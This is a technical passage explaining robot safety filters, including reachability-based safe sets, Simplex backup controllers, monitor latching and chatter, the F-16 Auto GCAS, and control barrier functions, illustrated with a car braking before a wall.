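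| 3 | 8.755 | 4.3 | −0.98 |

A monitor that computes h for the next state would allow two passes and reject the third. Full braking from that point would stop the car 36 cm from the wall.

The formula only applies to a car moving towards the wall. If the car is 1 m from the wall and reversing away from it at 2 m/s, squaring the speed gives h = −2, although the car is in no danger.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that which states can be kept safe also depends on the controller. A backup controller that brakes at only 0.5 m/s² needs 16 m to stop from 4 m/s. The states from which it can stop in time also form a safe set, but a smaller one that excludes the car at 10 m.

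### Safety as a game

Few robots have a safe set that can be written as a short formula. For the rest, engineers can compute the largest safe set numerically with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. This method treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid the failure set while an imagined opponent chooses disturbances, such as wind, a slope or model error, within stated bounds.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) traces the method to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed how to replace a game about whether the pursuer catches the evader with one about how close the pursuer gets. An optimal strategy for the second game is also optimal for the first.

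For a robot, the measure of closeness is a margin function g(x), which is negative exactly in the failure set. For the car it is simply the distance to the wall. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin over the whole future when the controller plays to make that number large and the opponent plays to make it small. A computer finds it by working backwards from a final time step H:

V_H(x) = g(x),

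V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

Here w is the disturbance. The smallest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the smallest margin after the next step. The minimum over w is inside the maximum over u, so the opponent chooses w after seeing the controller's action u, which is the cautious assumption. The computer repeats the backward step until the values stop changing.

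With one-second steps and no disturbance, the recursion gives these values, in metres, for two states of the car:

| State | No look-ahead | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m away at 4 m/s | 10 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5.5 m away at 5 m/s | 5.5 | 1 | −2.5 | −5 | −6.5 | −7 |

The lower row is the state the car with the one-second planner reached by accelerating. Looking one second ahead from there still shows a margin of 1 m. The values settle at h/(2a), so the recursion gives the same safe set as the algebra.

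The finished value function V gives the filter a safe set and an evasive policy. The largest safe set contains every state x where V(x) ≥ 0. The best evasive policy picks the action that maximises V at the next state, assuming the worst disturbance. The filter allows a proposed action if V at the next state would be at least zero under every disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the evasive action.

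In Wang and colleagues' example of a small car on a race track, the best evasive action always uses the full range of the accelerator and the steering. If the primary controller keeps pushing the car towards the boundary of the safe set, the car jerks back and forth between the primary and evasive policies. Filters based on barrier functions reduce this jerking by limiting how fast the car may approach the boundary.

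### Every disturbance, or most of them

A set of states is robustly safe if, from each one, some action keeps the robot in the set under every disturbance within the bounds. The set is safe with probability 1 − δ if some policy keeps the robot out of the failure set forever with at least that probability, whichever state in the set the robot starts from.

Suppose the floor in front of the wall is dry on 99% of approaches and oily on the rest. A dry floor reduces the car's braking by up to 0.1 m/s², and an oily one by up to 0.5 m/s². To be robustly safe at 4 m/s, the car must be able to stop on oil, which takes 16 m. To be safe with probability 99%, it needs only the 8.9 m it takes to stop on a dry floor. The car at 10 m is therefore in the probabilistic set but not the robust one. A warehouse vehicle that made a hundred such approaches a day could hit the wall about once a day.

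The period a probability covers matters as much as its size. Some methods limit the chance of failure at each time step rather than over the whole run. If that chance is 0.1% and there are ten steps a second, a robot has only a 55% chance of running for a minute without failing, assuming failures are independent.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be tolerable. They are more wary of such guarantees for cars, because a statistical assessment can easily miss rare but dangerous events.

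Robust guarantees fail if a disturbance exceeds the bound, so engineers have a reason to choose a generous one, but a larger bound makes the safe set smaller. If the disturbance could be as large as 1 m/s², it could cancel the car's brakes completely, so the car would be safe only if it was not moving towards the wall.

### Why the computation stops at about six variables

The usual way to compute V is to store its value at the points of a grid covering all states. With M points for each of n state variables, the grid has Mⁿ points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the counts for 101 points per variable. Two variables, as for the car and the wall, need 10,201 points. Four variables need over a hundred million, and six need over a trillion, which would take several terabytes to store. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, a position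 and a speed, so a seven-joint arm would need more than 10²⁸ points.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) shows that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the time horizon. It grows much faster as the grid gets finer, partly because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. With six variables, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 64 and the total computation by about 128.

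Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables in 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave the same limit in November 2026. Computation can be slow even within that limit. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that a value function for a scale-model vehicle took over 115 hours to compute on a powerful computer, even with a coarsened grid.

For smaller problems, the calculation has become much faster. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that handles a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds. It solves a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable, but takes 0.22 seconds with 51. A robot could therefore recompute its safe set while driving, for example when the road turns icy, instead of using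 one computed in advance for a dry road. Weekly and Bayen describe four variables as the limit for such use and note that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Grid solutions are also approximate. Weekly and Bayen found that, in their four-variable problem, some states near the boundary switched between safe and unsafe depending on the precision of the arithmetic. They advise treating a thin band there as uncertain. A filter should count that band as unsafe, because allowing an unsafe action can cause a crash, which is worse than losing some performance by blocking a safe one.

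Some larger problems have a structure that makes a grid unnecessary. *Contract2Reach* (2026) uses a 40-variable test problem in which 39 controls can be optimised independently, so the reference answer needs only one-dimensional calculations. Most robots have no such structure. Neural networks can approximate V for them, but they lack the grid method's assurance that a finer grid gives a more accurate answer.

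### The perfect filter

If engineers knew the largest safe set, they could design for safety and performance separately without losing any performance, a result that Hsu and colleagues state formally. From any state in that set, the perfect filter allows every action that keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance, and replaces any other action with one that does. The filtered robot is always safe, and the best performance it can reach equals that of the best safe controller.

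A controller that is safe under every disturbance never leaves the largest safe set, so the filter never changes its actions. The best safe controller therefore performs as well with the filter as without it. No other filtered controller can do better, because the filter makes that controller safe too.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learning. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner can propose any action but only safe ones take effect. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best filtered return, then the policy, run with the same filter, is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

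The filter's designers can ignore the task, but the primary controller must be optimised for the robot with the filter attached. The delivery robot described earlier, which kept driving towards a person in a narrow corridor, would have been stuck even with a perfect filter, because its planner used a model that left the filter out.

*FAITH* (2026) raises the related objection that the safe action closest to the proposed one may not be the best for the task. Under the theorem, this does not reduce performance because a well-optimised primary controller would propose the better action itself, but a controller trained without the filter has not learned to do so.

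The premise that fails most often is that the largest safe set is known. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute it for most robots of practical interest. A filter built on a smaller safe set still prevents failures, but it also blocks some safe actions, and performance suffers if the best safe controller needs them. For example, a filter designed for only half the car's braking strength would make the car slow down much earlier than necessary.

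The result also requires that the disturbance bounds hold and that the robot knows its state exactly. These conditions can fail because tyres wear and cameras cannot see behind a parked van. Engineers can widen the bounds to cover such errors, but this makes the safe set smaller. Oh and colleagues also assume that the dynamics and rewards stay the same over time, which is hard to maintain in a building where people move the furniture.

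A robot can usually start in the safe set by starting at rest in a clear space. It may still end up outside the set if something violates the model, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf. *FAITH* points out that a filter that searches only among safe actions then has nothing to return. A value function still ranks the actions. The car 5.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s will crash, but full braking, which ranks highest under V, reduces its impact speed to 3.7 m/s.

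### The robot that never moves

In a room where nothing else moves, the states in which a robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, because the robot can remain in it forever by doing nothing. A filter built on this set would prevent all collisions by forbidding all movement. Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot might leave some customers dissatisfied.

This filter satisfies the definition of safety, so a proof that a robot stays in some safe set is little evidence that the robot is useful. The size of the set matters. For the car, the largest safe set includes every state with h ≥ 0, and a filter built on it must let the car drive until it needs to brake.

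Standing still is no longer safe when other things can move. Suppose people in an open hall walk at up to 1.5 m/s and a robot there can move at only 1 m/s. If any contact counts as a failure and an imagined opponent controls the people, someone can always catch the robot, so the largest safe set is empty. Engineers can avoid this by counting only collisions while the robot is moving. Stopping is then safe everywhere, but in a crowd it may be the only action the filter allows.

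### The freezing robot

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, studied the "freezing robot problem". When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

Uncertainty about people's movements seems an obvious reason for a robot to find no safe path through a crowd. Someone who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 m after two seconds, an area of 28 m². With one person for every 5 m² of floor, five or six people could reach any given spot in that time, so a robot that avoids every place someone might be has nowhere to go.

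Better predictions help in sparse crowds, but Trautman argues that even perfect prediction of each person's path would not solve the problem. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, the gaps between them are too narrow, so the robot has to go round the whole group. The people would probably make room, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't take this into account. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

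Trautman's alternative is cooperative planning, which predicts the paths of the people and the robot jointly, assuming that they all adjust to avoid one another. He compared planners over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

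The comparison is persuasive because it used real crowds, though the exact densities may not apply to another robot or building. Problems can also begin well before a robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites a threefold drop in performance as density rises from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and counts creeping across a junction and merging too aggressively as forms of the same problem.

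Robots that give up their safety distance to keep moving can collide with people instead of freezing. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested one in a simulated factory. It kept about 1 m away from pedestrians and hit nobody when there were 10 of them, but with 50 there were about 2.5 collisions per run, although the factory was still far less crowded than Trautman's dining hall. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot joins a stream of people going its way, which made freezing much less common in the paper's tests.

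In the game, expecting cooperation removes some of the opponent's moves, so it can no longer steer every pedestrian into the robot's path. The largest safe set grows and the robot can move, but the guarantee no longer covers a person who fails to make way. Some filters adjust their assumptions about people to the behaviour they observe. Hsu and colleagues note that such filters usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time unless engineers add further assumptions about how people act. The traffic rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rely on such an assumption, that the car in front never brakes harder than b_max.

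## Switching to a verified backup controller

Nobody can compute the largest safe set for most robots, but engineers often know a simple manoeuvre that avoids an accident from many states, such as braking a car or levelling an aircraft's wings and climbing. The Simplex architecture builds a safety filter around such a manoeuvre. The filter lets the primary controller act as long as the manoeuvre would still work, and switches to the manoeuvre just before it would be too late.

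### One control cycle

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call a state recoverable if the backup controller could take over there and keep the machine safe forever. Their monitor runs once per decision period, which for the car approaching the wall would be 0.1 s. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes an action.
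2. The monitor predicts every state the robot could pass through during the period if it carried out that action.
3. The monitor checks that none of these states is a failure and that the robot will be in a recoverable state when the period ends.
4. If both checks succeed, the motors receive the proposed action. Otherwise they receive the backup's.

In the earlier example, the car starts 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and its primary controller always proposes full acceleration. The monitor accepts the first two proposals because they leave h = 2d − v² positive, at 2.38 and then 0.72. It rejects the third because h would fall to −0.98, and the car starts braking 9.18 m from the wall at 4.2 m/s.

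A simpler monitor could switch to the backup once h falls to a small margin ε, without checking the proposed action. (The formula printed in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has the inequality reversed, so the backup would engage while h is still large.) The margin has to cover everything that can happen before the next check. At 4.2 m/s, a tenth of a second of full acceleration lowers h by 1.7. With ε = 0.5, the monitor would allow the third acceleration, and the car would hit the wall at about 1 m/s despite full braking afterwards. Raising ε to 1.7 prevents that, but the monitor would then also override a primary controller that was already braking almost as hard as it could. A monitor that checks the state the proposed action would lead to avoids both errors.

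The same check can use time instead of distance. If the car coasts at 4 m/s, it uses up its 2 m margin in half a second, so any guarantee that it can still stop expires then. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) gives each guarantee an expiry time and calls the fallback when one control step or less remains. This helps when computing a new guarantee takes several steps, because the robot can rely on the old one in the meantime.

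Switching at the last moment gives the primary controller the most freedom, but the intervention is abrupt. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) instead chooses the switching time by a score that combines how recoverable the robot is, how much better recovering would be than continuing, and how abrupt the handover would be. The search excludes any time after the robot's predicted path first leaves the region from which recovery is guaranteed, even if the path later returns, because the robot would have no verified backup while outside it.

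### Precomputed regions and simulated backups

There are two main ways to check whether a state is recoverable. The first is to compute, before deployment, a region in which the backup keeps the robot safe. The monitor then only has to evaluate a formula such as h, which is fast, but such regions are hard to find for complicated robots and are often much smaller than necessary. Engineers also have to recompute the region if the surroundings change.

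The monitor can also simulate the backup while the robot is running. It starts from the state that the proposed action leads to and follows the backup until the robot reaches a backup set, a small safe set that engineers identified in advance. For the car, the backup set contains the states in which it stands still in front of the wall:

| Proposed acceleration | State afterwards | Distance needed to brake | Result of the simulation | Decision |
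|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.595 m, 4.1 m/s | 8.405 m | Stops 1.19 m from the wall | Accept |
| Second | 9.180 m, 4.2 m/s | 8.820 m | Stops 0.36 m from the wall | Accept |
| Third | 8.755 m, 4.3 m/s | 9.245 m | Hits the wall | Refuse |

The decisions match those based on h, although the monitor never used the formula. All the states from which the simulation succeeds form a safe set, which nobody has to write down explicitly.

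Backup sets usually come from practical knowledge of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues mention ground vehicles at rest in a safe place, aircraft circling in clear air and spacecraft coasting in orbits that stay clear of one another. Many of these sets are so thin that even a slight push takes the machine out of them. For instance, a nudge sets a parked car moving if its brakes are off. It is therefore better to use a backup controller that returns the machine to the set after a small disturbance.

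The simulation has to run long enough to reach the backup set. If it covered only 3 s, the car would still be moving at 1.1 m/s at the end of the first simulation, and the monitor would reject a safe action. The planner with the one-second horizon had the opposite problem and allowed unsafe actions. When the simulation is required to end in a backup set, a short horizon makes the monitor too cautious rather than unsafe.

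A longer simulation makes the filter less cautious but also less accurate, because small model errors add up. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a larger backup set shortens the simulation, so engineers can choose how much to compute in advance and how much to leave to the robot. They also note that a simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so the robot could hit something between two of them. Smaller time steps reduce this risk, and stricter limits at the checked moments can eliminate it.

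Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Predicting all possible states for a tenth of a second is fairly easy, but over an unlimited period the errors may grow until the prediction is useless, so they predict only one decision period at run time. For everything after that, they use a barrier certificate computed in advance, a function that proves the backup can never cross from the recoverable states into the unsafe ones. Because the numerical software that finds these functions sometimes returns wrong answers, they check each one with a separate logic solver.

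In reinforcement learning, simulating the backup before each action is called "model predictive shielding". The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes it as checking whether a command preserves a feasible backup trajectory. The method doesn't need a logical specification, so it is not a shield in the narrower sense used here.

### Why the robot stays safe

The safety proof is a short induction over control steps. It shows that the backup would keep the robot safe forever if it took over at the start of any step.

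The claim holds at the first step if the robot starts in a recoverable state, for example at rest in a clear place. Suppose it holds at some step. If the monitor accepts the proposed action, it has checked that the robot stays out of the failure set during the step and that the backup works from the state at the end. If the monitor rejects the action, the robot carries out the backup's action instead. The backup could keep the robot safe forever from the old state, so it still can after one step. Either way, the claim holds at the next step, and the robot never enters the failure set.

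In this argument, the primary controller only proposes actions, so the proof holds even if an attacker replaces that controller. The proof does require a correct prediction of the next state and a backup that behaves in reality as it did in the check.

Llanes, Abate and Coogan observe in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* that the backup controller may never have to run. If the primary controller always leaves enough room for the backup to take over safely, the backup serves only to certify that the robot could still reach safety.

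### Simulating every possible disturbance

A single simulation assumes that the robot's model is exact. If wind or a slippery floor can change the outcome, the monitor needs the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could reach under any disturbance within the bounds.

Suppose the floor can reduce the car's braking from 1 to as little as 0.9 m/s². After the second acceleration, the car would need between 8.82 and 9.8 m to stop. It has only 9.18 m, so the monitor rejects the second proposal instead of the third. The car then brakes after the first acceleration and stops between 0.26 and 1.19 m from the wall.

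Reachable sets are hard to compute exactly, so fast methods enclose them in a simpler shape. Llanes and colleagues use a box with one side for each state variable. They simulate a system with twice as many variables and no disturbances, which tracks the upper and lower corners of the box. If the whole box ends up inside the backup set, so does every state the robot could reach.

The method was tested on two quadrotors whose primary controllers sent both to the same point, and the quadrotors kept a safe distance apart. The state had eight variables, and a small computer on each vehicle found the reachable set in under 5 milliseconds, fast enough to update the commands 100 times a second. Grid methods for computing the largest safe set usually can't handle eight variables, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the reachable set computed here shows only what one particular backup controller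 can do.

Checking at run time can also give the primary controller much more freedom. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined a region computed in advance with a reachability calculation in the control loop. For an inverted pendulum, the method could verify recovery from a region of states more than twice as large as before. The calculation ran on cheap embedded processors.

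### Backups that nobody has verified

The designs described so far require a verified backup, which Maderbacher and colleagues called a very strong assumption. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The backup can be a neural network that sometimes gives dangerous commands.

At each step, the primary controller proposes one command, and the backup adds more to complete the sequence. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the robot avoids failure throughout the sequence and would continue to do so if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted sequence replaces the one in the monitor's memory. The robot then carries out the first command in memory and deletes it.

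After the car's second acceleration, the memory contains 4.2 s of braking followed by a command to stay still. If the car carried out the third proposal, no continuation could keep it safe, so the monitor rejects whatever the backup suggests and the car carries out the first stored braking command. The car also uses the stored command if the backup software crashes or the check takes too long.

The proof is again by induction, this time on the claim that the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. Only a checked sequence can replace the stored one, and after the robot executes the first command of a safe sequence, the remaining commands are still safe. The robot therefore needs one safe sequence to start with, such as staying parked, which is much easier to provide than a controller that works from every state the robot might reach.

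This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem. It shows that the primary controller keeps full control if all its commands leave a way to recover, the backup always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the monitor accepts every such sequence. Real backups sometimes miss safe sequences and real monitors sometimes reject them, which makes the robot less useful but does not reduce its safety.

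The method requires trusting the monitor and its model instead of the backup. A less obvious drawback is that a fixed list of commands can't react to anything, while a braking controller that measures its speed can compensate for a slippery patch. The monitor must therefore find a list that works under every disturbance, which gets harder as the list gets longer.

In a simulation, 15 F-16s flew across a circle towards one another, using neural networks to avoid collisions. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, and they moved in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues later added a way to blend the primary and backup commands in a group of robots, so that an intervention reduces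 performance less. They advise against the architecture for systems in which the monitor often runs out of time.

### Handing control back

After the danger has passed, the monitor determines when the primary controller may resume. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as a proposal passes the check. A latched monitor keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval.

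Latched and unlatched monitors both satisfy the proof, but they stop the car at different distances from the wall. A latched monitor brakes until the car has stopped, which leaves it 36 cm from the wall. An unlatched monitor blocks full acceleration only until the speed has dropped to 1.7 m/s, when one more pass of acceleration is just about safe. It allows that pass, and the car then stops 1 cm from the wall, which is too close for most passengers' comfort.

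Unlatched switching can also cause chatter, a rapid alternation between the two controllers. Suppose the engineers cautiously assume that the car's brakes are half as strong as they really are, so the monitor uses d − v² instead of 2d − v². Starting 20 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the car accelerates for three passes before the monitor switches to braking. Each pass of full braking then raises the margin by about 0.4, while each pass of full acceleration lowers it by about 1.2. The car settles into three passes of braking for every one of acceleration, so it lurches more than twice a second.

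Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable. They associate it with switching and recommend filters that correct an action gradually. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead count chatter among the faults of optimisation-based filters and prefer Simplex partly for that reason. Both kinds of filter can probably chatter if small changes near the boundary repeatedly turn the intervention on and off.

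A common remedy is hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for handing control back than for taking it away. If the cautious monitor returned control only after the margin had recovered to 4, the car would brake for about a second at a time. The car would lurch less often but wouldn't stop lurching, because the primary controller would still steer it toward the wall.

Some recoveries need latching because they have several stages. The driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026) commits to a verified recovery manoeuvre instead of replanning at every step. Simpler checks continue during the manoeuvre and can interrupt it if a new hazard appears. Afterwards, the normal planner resumes only if one of its proposals passes the full check.

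A latched backup could keep a robot from its task for a long time, so some designers set a recovery deadline. Adhikary and Dey require the backup to return the system from any state in the backup's region to the primary controller's region by the deadline, without leaving the backup's region on the way. They design several backups that sample the state at different rates, along with a policy that switches between them to limit the use of computing resources.

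Deadlines are harder to guarantee if the controller has to learn part of the dynamics while running. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) proves a bound on the recovery time for a controller of this kind that keeps a margin for estimation error. In a numerical example that starts outside the safe set, with h = −1.35, the bound was 2.324 s and the controller recovered in 0.528 s. A controller without the margin reached the boundary after 0.707 s but then left the safe set again, and h had fallen to −5.32 by the end of the 5 s run.

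The failed recovery is a good reason not to hand control back as soon as h reaches zero. A designer who relied on the bound would have allowed more than four times the actual recovery time in this case.

### Choosing among several backups

A car that is too close to an obstacle to brake may still be able to steer round it. A monitor with both manoeuvres available can accept any action that leaves at least one possible, which gives the primary controller more freedom. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule of this kind, in which the monitor waits until only one manoeuvre still works and then engages it just before it too becomes impossible. An Air Force system for avoiding mid-air collisions evaluates nine manoeuvres, and some experimental ground-avoidance systems for small drones evaluate three or more.

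The induction still works if the monitor switches from one backup to another, as long as the new backup can keep the robot safe starting from the current state. But the monitor might switch back and forth forever, so that no backup runs long enough for the robot to recover. A common solution is to require a minimum time between switches.

Jäger and colleagues choose among backups according to the robot's conditions. A backup that must work at every speed and on every bend has a small recoverable region, because the region must allow for the worst combination of speed and bend. They therefore divide the possible conditions into ranges before deployment and calculate how far the robot can stray from its path in each range and still recover. At run time, the monitor puts together the region for the current conditions and can choose the backup that recovers fastest.

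The researchers tested the method in two kinds of simulation and on a real wheeled robot, whose primary controller had learned to follow a path by imitating examples. The architecture kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and even the slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case matters more than the average because a monitor that is occasionally late could miss the last moment at which a backup works.

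Backups for different dangers can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and about to cross the edge of its permitted airspace, the climb that avoids the ground may take it over the edge. One modular design that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft may then break the other limit. An integrated design accounts for both dangers when selecting a manoeuvre. It can produce a better solution, but it costs more to develop and its parts are harder to verify separately.

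### Auto GCAS

The best-known switching system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the pilot is the primary controller. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that ground collisions by aircraft still under control account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre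 and pulled up harder himself.

The system continually simulates its backup controller to predict the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover, and compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the recovery begins and continues only until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, so the system is latched only briefly.

The F-16 version always uses the same manoeuvre, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and this one resembles what pilots learn in training. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots viewed the system very favourably because of this familiarity. A system that calculated the best escape for each situation could sometimes wait longer before intervening, for instance by turning into a valley.

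The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Because the first two take priority, the system does not attempt a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, when the speed is too low, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

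Pilots' behaviour explains much of this order. In one study, a pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection. The designers needed to know how late a recovery had to start to avoid seeming like a nuisance. They measured the time left until the last moment when a recovery would work. If it started with zero seconds left, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds left.

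This is close to the theoretical ideal of a least restrictive filter, which intervenes only when waiting would be unsafe. The usual reason for intervening so late is performance, but in the F-16 it also matters for safety, because a pilot bothered by needless interventions can turn the system off. By contrast, a lift door that reopens for no reason is only a minor annoyance, so its designers can accept many false alarms to keep it from closing on a person.

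Tests of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) gives the latest clearly dated count of rescues, nine F-16s and ten pilots by August 2020. The system's developers give higher totals on undated pages. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

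These rescues are strong evidence that a simple backup can work in real emergencies. They don't establish the system's overall success rate, because the totals leave out crashes it failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes, but that figure describes its capability rather than recorded outcomes. The armed forces are nevertheless extending its use. In 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported an upgrade of the F-16 version, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing it on two types of carrier aircraft.

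### When stopping is dangerous

A backup controller is only as good as the set of states it leads to. Stopping is the obvious backup for many robots, but standing still is not always possible or safe.

A circling aeroplane burns fuel, so its circle is no longer a safe set if the state includes remaining fuel. A spacecraft coasting in orbit uses no fuel, so it doesn't have this problem. Circling gives people time to intervene, but a backup controller that has to work without them must eventually land the aeroplane.

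Garmin's Autoland does this for light aircraft. When the pilot stops responding or someone presses a button, it finds an airport, flies there and lands. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes its first real use, in December 2025, when it landed a private plane near Denver after the cabin lost pressure and air traffic controllers could not reach the two pilots. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over, so this was a less severe test than a flight with no one able to take control. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded activation outside testing as of October 2026, although more than 2,500 aircraft had the system.

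A humanoid robot that freezes its joints in mid-stride will fall over. In the simplest model of balance, a robot moving forward at speed v with its centre of mass at height z can stop without taking another step only if its feet cover a point v√(z/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where g is gravitational acceleration. For a robot walking at 0.5 m/s with its centre of mass 1 m above the floor, this point is 16 cm ahead. If its foot extends only 12 cm ahead, it has to take another step to stop.

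The humanoid's backup controller therefore has to take a step and then balance, and the monitor must check that the foot has a clear place to land. Even standing still requires working motors and a charged battery, so an emergency stop that cuts the power would make the robot collapse, possibly onto someone nearby.

A car can stop almost anywhere, but it shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. If the backup set includes every state in which the car is stationary and touching nothing, the monitor will classify a stop on the tracks as safe. The engineers have to restrict the set to places clear of the tracks, so the monitor must check, before the car reaches the crossing, that the backup controller can stop it in one of those places.

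Suppose the car is 4 m long, the crossing is 6 m wide, and the car needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s. Once it is less than 8 m from the crossing at that speed, its only backup is to cross and stop on the far side, where it needs at least 4 m of free road. If it has exactly 4 m, the fastest way to do this without speeding up is to hold 4 m/s for 2.5 s and then brake for 4 s. This takes 6.5 s from the 8 m point. The monitor should let the car pass that point only if the road beyond the crossing is free and no train can arrive in that time. Otherwise the car must brake before the crossing, even if the tracks are still empty.

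A general-purpose emergency brake could undo this. *AutoAgent0* brakes cautiously as a last resort when it finds no acceptable trajectory, but the paper acknowledges that this response does not carry the same assurance as a verified manoeuvre. Braking is usually a sensible guess on an open road, but on the crossing it could leave the car in the path of a train. The monitor therefore has to keep a checked way off the tracks available until the car is clear.

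## Correcting an action by optimisation

A switching filter can choose only between the primary controller's action and the backup's. If the car's primary controller requests full acceleration when that would be unsafe, the filter applies full braking, even if a gentler correction would have kept the car safe. Other filters search all the actions the motors can produce and return the safe one closest to the proposed action. Some of these check safety with a formula evaluated at the current state, while others compute a short plan that ends in a safe state.

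### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Barrier functions began as a way to check systems whose behaviour was already fixed. If a function h starts non-negative and the system can never make it negative, the system stays in the set where h ≥ 0. Hsu and colleagues credit Wieland and others with extending the idea to systems whose action has yet to be chosen. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) then combined this extension with an optimisation that a robot can solve as it moves.

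A control barrier function is a function h for which, in every state of the safe set, some permitted action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here α is a rate constant that the engineer chooses. The filter allows only actions that satisfy this inequality, so h may fall quickly while it is large but must level off as it nears zero.

On the boundary of the set, h is zero and the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition for an invariant set. Inside the set, h decreases at a relative rate of at most α, so it never falls below h(0)e^(−αt). If h starts at 4 and α is 1 per second, h is still at least 1.47 after one second and 0.54 after two.

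Most robots have dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which doubling the action doubles its effect. The inequality is then linear in u, and the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x), with u within the actuator limits.

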